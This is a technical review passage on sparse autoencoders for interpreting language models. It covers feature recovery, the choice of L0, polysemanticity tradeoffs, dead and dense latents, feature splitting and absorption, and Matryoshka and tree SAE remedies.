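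TopK's success suggests that strict competition works well when each input has about the same number of active features. Here that number had a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a fixed limit of 20 was nearly right. This cannot fully explain the result, because BatchTopK had the same average limit and could vary the number of latents per input, which should have suited the data at least as well. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a hard limit on every input leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. That is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the cause.

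In the second version, the features differed widely in frequency, as they probably do in language models. The most common feature appeared in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about three in a million. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered between 7% and 9%. Nearly all of the recovered features were common.

The frequencies largely explain why the rare features were lost. In this distribution, the most common 9% of features account for nearly 60% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. If an SAE recovered only that 43%, learning the remaining 1,800 or so features would barely reduce its average error. Competition for a limited number of latents therefore tends to select features by how much error they remove.

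TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark whose features are correlated, so its advantage does not depend entirely on the features being independent. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

However, the advantage did not show up on a language model, where TopK SAEs with partly random weights scored nearly as well as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's better recovery is an artefact of the simplified data. That may go too far, because nobody can measure recovery directly in a language model, and if the scores barely differ between trained and partly random weights, they could also fail to reflect a real difference between TopK and other SAEs.

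### When too few latents may be active

In that experiment, the SAEs had the right L0. Researchers studying a language model have to choose L0 without knowing how many features are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that setting L0 too low makes an SAE mix features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's simplest data have five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. One of them, feature 0, tends to occur with each of the other four. With an L0 of 2, a BatchTopK SAE learned all five features perfectly. When L0 was lowered to 1.8 and training started from the correct solution, the latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component of feature 0. When feature 0 tended to be absent when the others were present, these latents acquired a negative component instead.

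A simplified case explains both results. Suppose the latent for feature 1 is active whenever that feature is present, but the limit leaves no room for feature 0's latent. Feature 0 is present, with a strength of one, on 60% of the inputs that contain feature 1 and on 30% of the rest. When feature 1 is absent, the best guess for feature 0 is 0.3, which the SAE's constant offset can supply. When feature 1 is present, the best guess is 0.6, so feature 1's latent should add the other 0.3. This lowers the average squared error on those inputs from 0.33 to 0.24. If feature 0 were rarer in the presence of feature 1, the latent would have to subtract some of it.

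Negative components could be especially confusing in language models, where most topics exclude most others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that a latent for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

This example has no superposition. The features are perpendicular, so they satisfy the classical bound on overlap for any number of active features. The example violates the assumption that the SAE may use as many atoms as the input has active features.

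A larger test used 50 perpendicular features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned them exactly. With an L0 of 18, the SAE mixed some features but still learned many correctly, and with an L0 of 5, mixing affected every latent. At an L0 of 5, the mixed latents had an average squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features, so they did better on the training objective. With an L0 of 1 or 2, the mixed latents explained more than twice as much variance as the true ones.

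Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction quality against L0 and preferring the SAE that reconstructs best at each L0. If L0 is too low, this method rejects the correct dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat the mixing as a form of feature hedging, a term from earlier work by Chanin and others. That work found that SAEs also mix correlated features when they have too few latents in total. In both cases the SAE cannot represent each feature separately, and mixing features in one latent limits the resulting error.

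They also propose a way to estimate the right L0 from the dot products between inputs and atoms, without knowing the features. A pure atom should have almost no overlap with most inputs, because its feature is usually absent, whereas a mixed atom also overlaps with inputs that contain its other components. The method ranks these dot products and tracks one well below the top, which should be small if the atoms are pure. For the 50 features, this value was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

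For SAEs with 32,768 latents on layers of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the value rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200. The SAEs near that point were also the best at predicting labelled concepts from a few latents. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

The agreement between two measures makes this more convincing, but neither shows that a language model has about 200 active features per token. There may be no single right value. At an L0 of 750, some atoms seemed purer than at 200 while others seemed more mixed, which suggests that the same setting can be too strict for some latents and too loose for others.

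### The price of pure atoms

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, ask when mixed atoms are the best solution. They treat an SAE as a way of sending messages. The rate is the average number of active latents, and the distortion is the average squared error. They add a third quantity, polysemanticity, which is the average over all atoms of

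$$1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell)$$

where $v_\ell$ is the direction of ground-truth feature $\ell$. An atom along a single feature scores 0, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular features scores 1/2.

If two perpendicular features, $v_1$ and $v_2$, always occur together, each with a strength of one, then every input that contains them is $v_1 + v_2$. The table compares three ways to describe this input.

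| Description | Active latents | Squared error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mixed atom along $v_1 + v_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One pure atom | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two pure atoms | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With only one latent allowed, the mixed atom reconstructs the input perfectly, while a pure atom leaves an error of 1. With two latents allowed, the pure atoms are equally accurate but give a longer description. A penalty on total activity also favours the mixture, because a mixed atom of length one needs an activation of about 1.41, while the two pure atoms need a total of 2.

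Mencattini and colleagues' most general theorem is that, for any data and any class of SAEs, a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never lower the best achievable rate at a given distortion, or the best achievable distortion at a given rate. This is because the best SAE that satisfies an additional requirement cannot beat the best SAE without it. The two may perform equally well, so the theorem does not show that pure atoms always raise the rate or distortion. Their statement that stricter monosemanticity is "never a free lunch" is stronger than what they prove, and they acknowledge elsewhere that for some data the increase can be zero.

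A second theorem quantifies the disadvantage of monosemantic SAEs, but under much narrower assumptions. The features are perpendicular, each is either absent or present with a strength of one, and an atom includes a feature fully or not at all. For a monosemantic SAE, the rate and the distortion then add up to the average number of features present, as in the two lower rows of the table. Each additional active latent removes exactly one unit of error, while a mixed atom can remove two. If the best mixed SAE within a rate of $k$ has lower error than every monosemantic SAE within that rate, a monosemantic SAE needs a rate above $k$ to match it.

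They also work out when mixing pays if the features sometimes occur apart. With three features, two latents and both latents allowed to be active, replacing a pure atom for feature $j$ with a joint atom for features $i$ and $j$ lowers the error if

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk}$$

Each $p$ is the probability that exactly the listed features are present. The left side is the probability that $i$ and $j$ occur together, and the right side is the probability that $j$ occurs without $i$. Mixing is therefore advantageous when feature $i$ is present in more than half of the cases where feature $j$ is present. If only one latent may be active, the condition is weaker, because $i$ and $j$ only have to occur together more often than $j$ occurs without any other feature.

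Mencattini and colleagues conclude that joint occurrence drives mixing and that correlation, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso emphasise, is at best a proxy. The difference may arise because Mencattini and colleagues set the SAE's offsets to zero. In the example with features 0 and 1, the latent for feature 1 would then have to supply the whole 0.6, however common feature 0 was elsewhere. With a learned offset, it supplies only the difference between 0.6 and 0.3, so whether it mixes depends on correlation. The threshold of one half also depends on their assumptions, because mixing can help at much weaker associations if atoms may contain part of a feature.

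Mencattini and colleagues also found the tradeoff in an experiment with 20 features in six dimensions, where the directions could not all be perpendicular. They trained TopK SAEs with limits of 1 to 8 active latents and penalised mixed atoms to varying degrees. Purer dictionaries needed more active latents or left larger errors. The tradeoff therefore extends beyond perpendicular features, although the exact formulas apply only to perpendicular ones.

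They then used the theory to assess measures of interpretability. They reasoned that if one SAE has both lower L0 and lower error than another, it should be at least as polysemantic. But on TopK SAEs for Gemma, the SAE with lower L0 and error had the better auto-interpretability score in 89% of such pairs. This is only a weak reason to doubt that the scores measure polysemanticity, because the theorem compares the best possible SAEs under given limits on L0 and error, and trained SAEs may fall short of the best by different amounts. One SAE can therefore be sparser, more accurate and less polysemantic than another without contradicting the theorem.

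Mencattini and colleagues infer that if the best SAE is mixed, making it purer without raising its rate or distortion requires different training data, not just a better architecture. This holds within their model, but researchers can also accept a higher rate. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test with 50 features, raising L0 from 5 to 11 made the pure solution optimal on the same data.

An SAE's objective rewards short, accurate descriptions. These consist of single features only if the features occur apart often enough and the SAE may use as many latents at once as there are features present. Raising L0 would not help with two features that always occur together, because pure atoms could at best do as well as the mixed one. Adding latents would not remove the incentive to mix either, because a mixed atom could shorten descriptions even in a dictionary with room for both pure atoms. In a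 hierarchy of features, the same pressure can lead to absorption.

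## Why do some units never win, and what do the remedies change?

Competition can distribute units among features only if every unit takes part. In competitive learning, only the winner moves towards the input, so a unit that keeps losing stays where it is and may never win, in which case it is called dead.

Suppose three units learn times of day that are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the units start at 0.3, 0.6 and 5. The third unit is farther from every input than the second, so it never wins and stays at 5. The other two settle at 1/4 and 3/4 and leave 25% of the variance unexplained, whereas three working units would leave 11.1%.

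A dead unit isn't always obviously out of place. Rumelhart and Zipser ran into the problem when they trained units on letters drawn on a grid. The letters left many grid points unused, so a unit that happened to start with most of its weight on those points could lose every time.

### Classical remedies

Their main solution, leaky learning, also moves the losers towards each input, at about a tenth of the winner's rate. With rates of 0.01 and 0.001, the unit at 5 drifts towards the average of the data. After about 1,700 inputs it reaches 1.3, which is close enough to win the latest times of day. But the leak also changes where the units settle. Two units on the same data would settle at about 0.30 and 0.70 instead of 0.25 and 0.75, because each unit still moves slightly towards the inputs it loses. A smaller leak shifts these positions less but takes longer to bring a distant unit close enough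 to win.

Rumelhart and Zipser also tried making a unit more sensitive each time it lost and less sensitive each time it won. They warned that this might distort the learning somewhat. *Adding a Conscience to Competitive Learning* (DeSieno, 1988) develops a related idea, a "conscience" that handicaps frequent winners. In a common form of the rule, the winner is the unit with the highest value of

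$$-\lVert x - w_i \rVert^2 + \gamma\left(\frac{1}{n} - f_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of units, $f_i$ is the share of recent inputs that unit $i$ has won, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the handicap. DeSieno wanted the units to learn faster and to approximate the density of the data better. The density of units does not match the density of the data under ordinary competitive learning, but it does if all units win equally often.

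However, equal use can conflict with accurate reconstruction. Suppose 90% of inputs are 0 and 10% are 1. Two units at 0 and 1 reconstruct every input perfectly. To win half of the inputs, the second unit would have to win many of the zeros as well as the ones. It would then settle at 0.2, leaving 89% of the variance unexplained. It would also respond to both groups, so forcing equal use would make a clean unit polysemantic.

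A weak handicap avoids this. In the formula above, $\gamma$ disturbs the correct division only if it exceeds 1.25. But rescuing the unit at 5 in the first example would take a $\gamma$ of about 32, so a handicap strong enough to rescue a distant unit may disturb the correct division if it is left in place.

Mozer dealt with this by making the pressure temporary. He added a term to the training error that grows as the units' shares of wins become less equal:

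$$\sum_i \left(\frac{1}{n} - f_i\right)^2$$

He reduced its weight to zero because he thought the constraint should not be part of the final solution. In his image compression experiment, the weight started at 0.005 and fell by 0.0001 every 100 trials, so it reached zero after 5,000 of the 125,000 trials. Gradually reducing the weight to zero would also fix the example with zeros and ones, because the unit at 0 would win all the zeros again, and the unit at 0.2 would win only the ones and move to 1.

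### How latents die

SAEs have the same problem. When a ReLU latent is inactive on an input, a tiny change to its weights has no effect on the reconstruction, so training on that input doesn't change the latent. If it is inactive on every input, it never updates. A TopK latent can also die even when its drive is positive, if at least $k$ other latents always have larger drives.

Some latents are dead before training begins. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces many of these deaths to a few dimensions with unusually large values. For example, suppose two-dimensional activations have a mean of (10, 0), and each coordinate stays within 1 of its mean. If the SAE doesn't subtract this mean, a latent with encoder weights of (−0.8, 0.6) has a drive between −9.4 and −6.6, so it can never be active, even if its weights suit the variation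 around the mean.

Others die because activating them increases the reconstruction error. Suppose the input is (1, 0), and a latent's encoder weights are also (1, 0) but its atom is (0, 1). Activating the latent at a strength of 1 raises the squared error from 1 to 2, so training suppresses it. If its atom were (1, 0), the same activation would reduce the error to 0.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposes a similar explanation for a group of nearly dead latents that Bricken and colleagues had found. These latents were active on roughly one token in ten million, and almost none were interpretable. Their encoder weights pointed in nearly the same direction, and retraining the SAE from a new random start produced that direction again, but their atoms looked random. Anthropic concluded that the penalty had suppressed these latents before they learned a useful atom. The shared direction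 came from the way training had lowered their activity, so it recurred without representing a feature.

### Resampling and the auxiliary loss

Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them. At four points in training, they gave a new atom to each latent that had been inactive for 12,500 steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. They copied each atom from an input and scaled it to length one, choosing inputs with probability proportional to the square of the SAE's loss on them. The new encoder weights pointed the same way but were a fifth of the usual size, to limit disruption to other latents.

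Resampling lowered the loss more than leaving the dead latents alone or giving them new random weights. It changes only the point from which a latent starts again and leaves the training objective the same. A resampled latent can die again if it reduces the error by less than its penalty adds to the loss.

Gao and colleagues do change the objective. Their auxiliary loss gives dead latents the task of reconstructing whatever the live ones missed. If $e = x - \hat{x}$ is the remaining error, and $\hat{e}$ is a reconstruction of it from the dead latents with the largest drives (typically 512 of them), the full loss is

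$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2$$

with $\alpha$ usually 1/32. They also start each latent with encoder weights parallel to its atom, which prevents the initial mismatch in the example above.

Without such remedies, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. With both remedies, only 7% were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and described GPT-4. In 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported much higher shares for the larger of its three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet:

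| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | about 65% | 11.7 million |

Both groups counted a latent as dead if it was inactive for 10 million tokens. But they used different language models, sparsity rules and amounts of training, so the remedies may not explain the whole difference.

Dead latents remain common, according to Barez and colleagues, but their share varies widely. The 2026 study of outliers used identical SAEs, with the same auxiliary losses, and found almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Sparsity also affects the share. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) trained SAEs with Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, but some of the sparsest never used all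 their latents.

Some recent methods are meant to prevent latents from dying rather than revive them afterwards. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, occupy relatively few dimensions, so most of a randomly chosen atom lies outside the space the data use. Starting the atoms inside that space substantially reduced the number of dead latents and improved reconstruction. *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the latents throughout training. On two language models, this reduced the share of dead latents in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents from about 20% to nearly zero, without resampling or an auxiliary loss.

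### Does forced use create false latents?

Deleting a dead latent would leave every reconstruction unchanged, so its presence doesn't make the live latents false, but it does waste capacity. If 70% of a 32,000-latent dictionary is dead, only 9,600 latents are available to represent features. Rare features are the most likely to go without a latent, and the shortage can also lead live latents to mix features.

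Latents can also be dead when the data still have features to find. On its artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found more dead latents at low L0 despite an auxiliary loss, especially in Matryoshka SAEs. Most of these latents were still active occasionally, which suggested that training had settled on a poor solution. A version of the auxiliary loss adapted to Matryoshka SAEs left fewer latents dead and produced a better SAE, so at least some of the dead latents could be useful.

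But a remedy can also revive a latent when there is no feature for it to match. Rescuing the third unit in the time-of-day example lowers the error even though the data have no clusters, so lower error is weak evidence that a revived latent matches a feature. The auxiliary loss has the same problem, because it trains dead latents to reconstruct error that may contain noise as well as missed features.

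The best evidence that forcing latents into use can do harm comes from Chen and colleagues, who lost rarer features when they aimed for equally active latents. The auxiliary loss is much less strict, since it acts only on latents that have been inactive for a long time. Even so, Gao and colleagues note that it sets a lower limit of roughly one activation per 10 million tokens. A latent that correctly represents a rarer feature would count as dead, and the auxiliary loss could pull it towards something else.

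A more direct test would give an SAE more latents than there are ground-truth features and check what a remedy does to the extra ones. Spratling and Johnson's experiment with 32 units and 16 bars comes close, but its surplus units could remain idle. On language models, the usual evidence for a remedy is a smaller share of dead latents or better reconstruction, but neither shows whether the latents have learned missed features, split features arbitrarily, or fitted noise.

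### Latents that are active on much of the input

Some latents have the opposite problem and are active on a large share of tokens. These dense latents are hard to describe, and perhaps a method meant to find sparse features should not produce them.

Gao and colleagues found several dense units that recurred across SAEs for GPT-2 small. The densest was active on about 40% of tokens and became more active later in a text, while another was active on about 35% and was more active earlier. Both would apparently have been active more often if TopK had not removed their weaker activations. Competition may therefore have made two gradual measures of position look more selective than they were.

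Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training creates dense latents, which they defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They identified the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, removed it from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. Very few dense latents formed. Many more formed when they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

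This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something specific in the network's activations, but it does not show that each one is a separate feature. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents may span the right subspace without pointing along the directions the network uses, and that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. One reason could be that an SAE's activations can't be negative, so it needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is positive half the time, each latent is active on about half the input. Gao and colleagues had suggested a less favourable explanation for the pairs they saw, in which the second latent merely cancels false activations of the first.

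Interventions provide evidence that the network uses at least some of these directions. Removing one changed the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, much more than removing random directions did. Other dense latents in the same layer raised or lowered the probability of many tokens with the same first letter. But Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they studied.

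Some dense latents may not have one fixed meaning. One pair of latents seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the directions of such latents and asked another language model which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the verdict was unclear in at most about 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These latents would look polysemantic across a whole dataset even if the network used them consistently within each text.

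The SAE's settings also affect the number of dense latents. On GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found many more when they raised $k$ to 512, close to the number of dimensions. Anthropic found that a penalty sparing strong activations improved reconstruction at a given L0, but produced more dense latents and made the dictionary harder to interpret. A dense latent can thus reflect the network, the training method or both. Some researchers add a penalty to remove dense latents. This may make a dictionary look cleaner by obscuring information that the network uses on most tokens.

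## Does a dictionary split one concept into too many features?

An SAE with too few latents may miss rare features or mix common ones. With many latents, it may split one concept among several. Each of these latents can look cleaner than the broad one it replaced because it responds to a narrower range of text.

### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing size on the same small language model and found that one latent in a small dictionary could become several in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. In the dictionary with 512 latents, one responded to base64. Three did in the dictionary with 4,096, and many more did in the one with 16,384.

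Of the three base64 latents, one preferred letters and another preferred digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. The digit latent and the letter latent raised the probability of similar next tokens, but the digit latent favoured digits far less. This fits how the model's tokenizer works, since it merges neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token never follows another. The dictionary's training did not use the model's predictions, so this difference in predicted tokens is good evidence that the split matches a distinction the model makes.

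Other splits look less useful. One of the larger dictionaries had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of true features, which smaller dictionaries summarise. If so, splitting should stop once a dictionary is large enough. But an SAE's objective can reward splitting whether or not such a set exists.

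### One latent for every input

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives an example. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs, independently of each other. Two latents, one for each feature, give an L0 of 0.2. Three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, reconstruct the inputs equally well with an L0 of 0.19. Adding the third latent always lowers L0 by the share of inputs that contain both features, even if the features are independent.

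At the extreme, this produces a dictionary with one atom per input, which is perfectly sparse and accurate but only copies the data.

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose choosing the dictionary that gives the shortest description instead. A larger dictionary then has a cost, because it takes more information to specify which latents are active. The number of bits per input is roughly

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

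where $D$ is the number of latents and $B$ is the number of bits for each activation. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per activation needs about 1,405 bits per token. By the same formula, a dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens needs about 2,000 bits, despite its L0 of 1. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently from multiplying the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) The SAE's description is still shorter, although it is also less accurate, since it leaves 7% of the variance unexplained.

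Description length can also distinguish between splits. With the most efficient codes, the two latents for A and B take 0.94 bits per input and the three latents take 0.95, so the split makes the description slightly longer. If A and B occurred together on 5% of inputs instead of 1%, the three latents would take only 0.86 bits.

On images of handwritten digits, the dictionary that gave the shortest description had latents that resembled pen strokes. Sparser dictionaries had latents that resembled whole digits, and less sparse ones had latents for small fragments. Strokes seem the most sensible parts, but a network that processes the images need not use the parts that give the shortest description.

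### Why a general latent falls silent

Splitting can also leave the general latent in place but stop it from firing on some inputs it should cover. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) calls this "feature absorption" and shows why a sparsity penalty encourages it.

Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $w$ the direction for whatever else is specific to the word "short". Both have length one and they are perpendicular. The word "short" produces the vector $s + w$, while an S word without a latent of its own produces just $s$. Now let the latent for "short" take over a fraction $\delta$ of the first-letter direction:

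| Latent | Encoder weights | Atom | Activation on "short" | Activation on other S words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | $s - \delta w$ | $s$ | $1 - \delta$ | 1 |
| "Short" | $w$ | $w + \delta s$ | 1 | 0 |

The reconstruction of "short" is $(1-\delta)s + (w + \delta s)$, which equals $s + w$ for any $\delta$, so all these solutions have the same reconstruction error. But the total activity on "short" falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, so the penalty is lowest at full absorption.

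This derivation lets the atom for "short" grow longer as it absorbs more. If its length is fixed at one, the total activity is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to about 1.41. The reduction is smaller, but full absorption is still the best solution. Full absorption also reduces the number of active latents from two to one, so limits on L0 encourage it too.

After full absorption, the general latent responds to words that start with S, except "short". If every S word had its own latent, the general one would never be active. If only some did, the words it missed would depend on which ones the dictionary happened to represent separately.

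Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. The SAE recovered the features exactly when they were independent. When one feature occurred only together with another, the first feature's latent absorbed the second feature's direction. Absorption therefore doesn't require superposition or a shortage of latents. It doesn't require a perfect hierarchy either. When the narrower feature occurred with the general one 95% of the time, the general latent's activation fell from 1 to 0.67 on inputs that contained both.

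### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma-2-2B, using a task with obvious right answers. They prompted the model to name the first letter of a word, after examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T". For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier fitted to labelled examples, on the model's activations at the word. Then, in each of many public SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, they found the latent whose encoder weights best matched the probe.

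No SAE's latents classified words as well as the probes did. At low L0, the latents were specific but missed many words, while at high L0 they detected more words but also responded to wrong ones.

One latent seemed to detect words starting with S and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the general latent's. However, the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the first-letter direction.

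Removing this latent's contribution greatly weakened the model's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers first took the probe's direction out of the latent's atom, removing what remained of the contribution had no significant effect. The model was therefore using the first-letter information, but the SAE had assigned it to a latent that appeared to represent something else.

They then measured how often this happened. They counted a case of absorption when the probe classified a word correctly, all the main latents for that letter were silent, and one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. That latent's atom also had to point at least slightly along the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the fraction of correctly classified words that met these conditions.

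Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents or lower L0, as we would expect from the derivation, and it varied widely between letters. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because the test misses cases where the general latent is only weakened or where several latents share the absorbed direction. The test also can't detect absorption after layer 17 of Gemma, because by then the model has copied the letter to a later position in the text.

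Similar gaps appear outside spelling. Bricken and colleagues' main latent for Arabic script did not activate on a common prefix meaning "the", where another Arabic latent did. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues studied a model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent.

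### New information or a new description

A larger dictionary may also find features that a smaller one missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these from split features by "stitching", which means adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. The reconstruction improves if the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and gets worse if the smaller SAE already represented that information, because it is then counted twice.

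In a comparison of SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2 small, adding a latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one tended to improve reconstruction if the latent's atom had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every atom in the smaller SAE. By this standard, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, or 43%, were new. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher on text that activated this latent than on other text, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

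The remaining latents mostly represented the same information again. When Leask and colleagues swapped groups of latents in the smaller SAE for their counterparts in the larger one, average error and average L0 both fell. But the 0.7 cut-off is a rule of thumb. An equal mixture of three perpendicular atoms from the smaller SAE has a similarity of 0.58 with each, so it would count as new even though the smaller SAE could already represent it.

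A large dictionary can also become sparser by learning such mixtures. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes independently. Six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", need only one active. All nine would look monosemantic, but none would correspond to a colour or a shape alone.

To look for mixtures, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the atoms of the first. It used 2,304 latents to describe 49,152 atoms, with about four latents for each atom. The atom for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The atom for rugby included sports, Ireland and words starting with R. Absorption would produce these first-letter parts, since a word's latent takes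 over the direction for its first letter.

Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This test is fairly easy because the other four options were random latents, so the broad topic would often be enough to identify the right one. The meta-SAE also left 45% of the variation between atoms unexplained, which may include much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous scientists. Its parts aren't necessarily more basic than the first SAE's latents, since it uses the same kind of sparsity rule.

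Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

### Are the hierarchies real?

Features are not false just because they differ between dictionary sizes. The same text can be both base64 and, more specifically, digits in base64, and the model's predictions depend on both. Chanin and colleagues also found separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L, and don't consider this split a problem because both latents are easy to identify. Absorption is harder to defend, because "starts with S, except 'short'" isn't a level in any sensible hierarchy.

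Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, provide some evidence that dictionaries follow real hierarchies. They consider families such as fruit, whose members (apple, banana and so on) each combine a shared direction of length one with a perpendicular direction of their own, of strength $\alpha$. If $k$ members are present, describing them separately takes $k$ active latents. A single latent for the shared direction takes one but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each active latent, the shared latent is cheaper when

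$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

If only one member is present, the shared latent never gives a lower loss than the narrow latents. If two are present and $\alpha^2$ is 0.5, it gives a lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 1. Zhang and colleagues call this collapse "absorption" too, although here the general latent replaces the narrow ones.

A test of the theory used SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, and word families from WordNet, a database of word meanings. For each family, the test compared how well the SAE's atoms matched the shared direction with how well they matched the individual members. Across families not used to develop the measure, the difference followed the predicted order, with rank correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. Random groups of words from different families did not show this pattern.

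The dictionaries therefore reflect something about real word families. But the random groups did not match the real ones in word frequency or similarity of form, which might explain part of the result. Zhang and colleagues also used a different measure in each layer, after an earlier measure turned out to depend mostly on family size. Even if the families are real, exactly how a dictionary divides a family among latents could be arbitrary.

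Researchers can also see hierarchies that aren't there. A common test treats one latent as the parent of another if it is active whenever the other is. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found that a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" seemed to be the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat", only because it was also weakly active on those two words. A dense latent, active on 20% of tokens, passed the test as the parent of most of the interpretable narrower latents. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both latents' atoms to point along the narrower concept's direction, as estimated by a probe.

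### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced, are the best-known remedy for absorption. Their training loss adds up the errors of the nested dictionaries:

$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from only the first $m$ latents, and the sum covers several values of $m$. In the "short" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the general latent but not the one for "short". This dictionary's squared error on "short" is 1 if the general latent is active and 2 if it is inactive. With atoms of length one and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, full absorption saves only about 0.06 in the penalty, so it no longer lowers the total loss.

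Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial features arranged in a tree. In an ordinary SAE, a general latent did not activate when one of its narrower features was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, the general latent stayed active, and the atoms closely matched the ground-truth features. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs with an L0 of 40 had much less absorption than ordinary ones but explained slightly less of the variance.

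*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), summarising results from the SAEBench benchmark, reports that Matryoshka SAEs also reduce splitting and the mixing of independent features. But it adds that nothing guarantees that the same general features will appear in every training run. Tree SAEs go further by letting a narrow latent be active only when its parent is. They did at least as well as Matryoshka SAEs on splitting and absorption in Cao and colleagues' comparison.

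These methods help if the network's features form a hierarchy, but they may impose a hierarchy where none exists. Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of the 3,200 independent features in Korznikov and colleagues' first experiment. If the data were times of day, spread evenly, nested dictionaries would probably learn broad periods and then divide them into narrower ones, although the data contain no such divisions.

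### Opposites and neighbouring patches

Some splitting is unrelated to hierarchies. Most SAEs don't allow negative activations, and Zhu and colleagues argue that this splits pairs such as male and female into separate features, even though a network may represent them as opposite directions along one line. Their AbsTopK SAE keeps the $k$ activations that are largest in absolute value, so its latents can be negative. In pairs of sentences that differed only in one word, one latent was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

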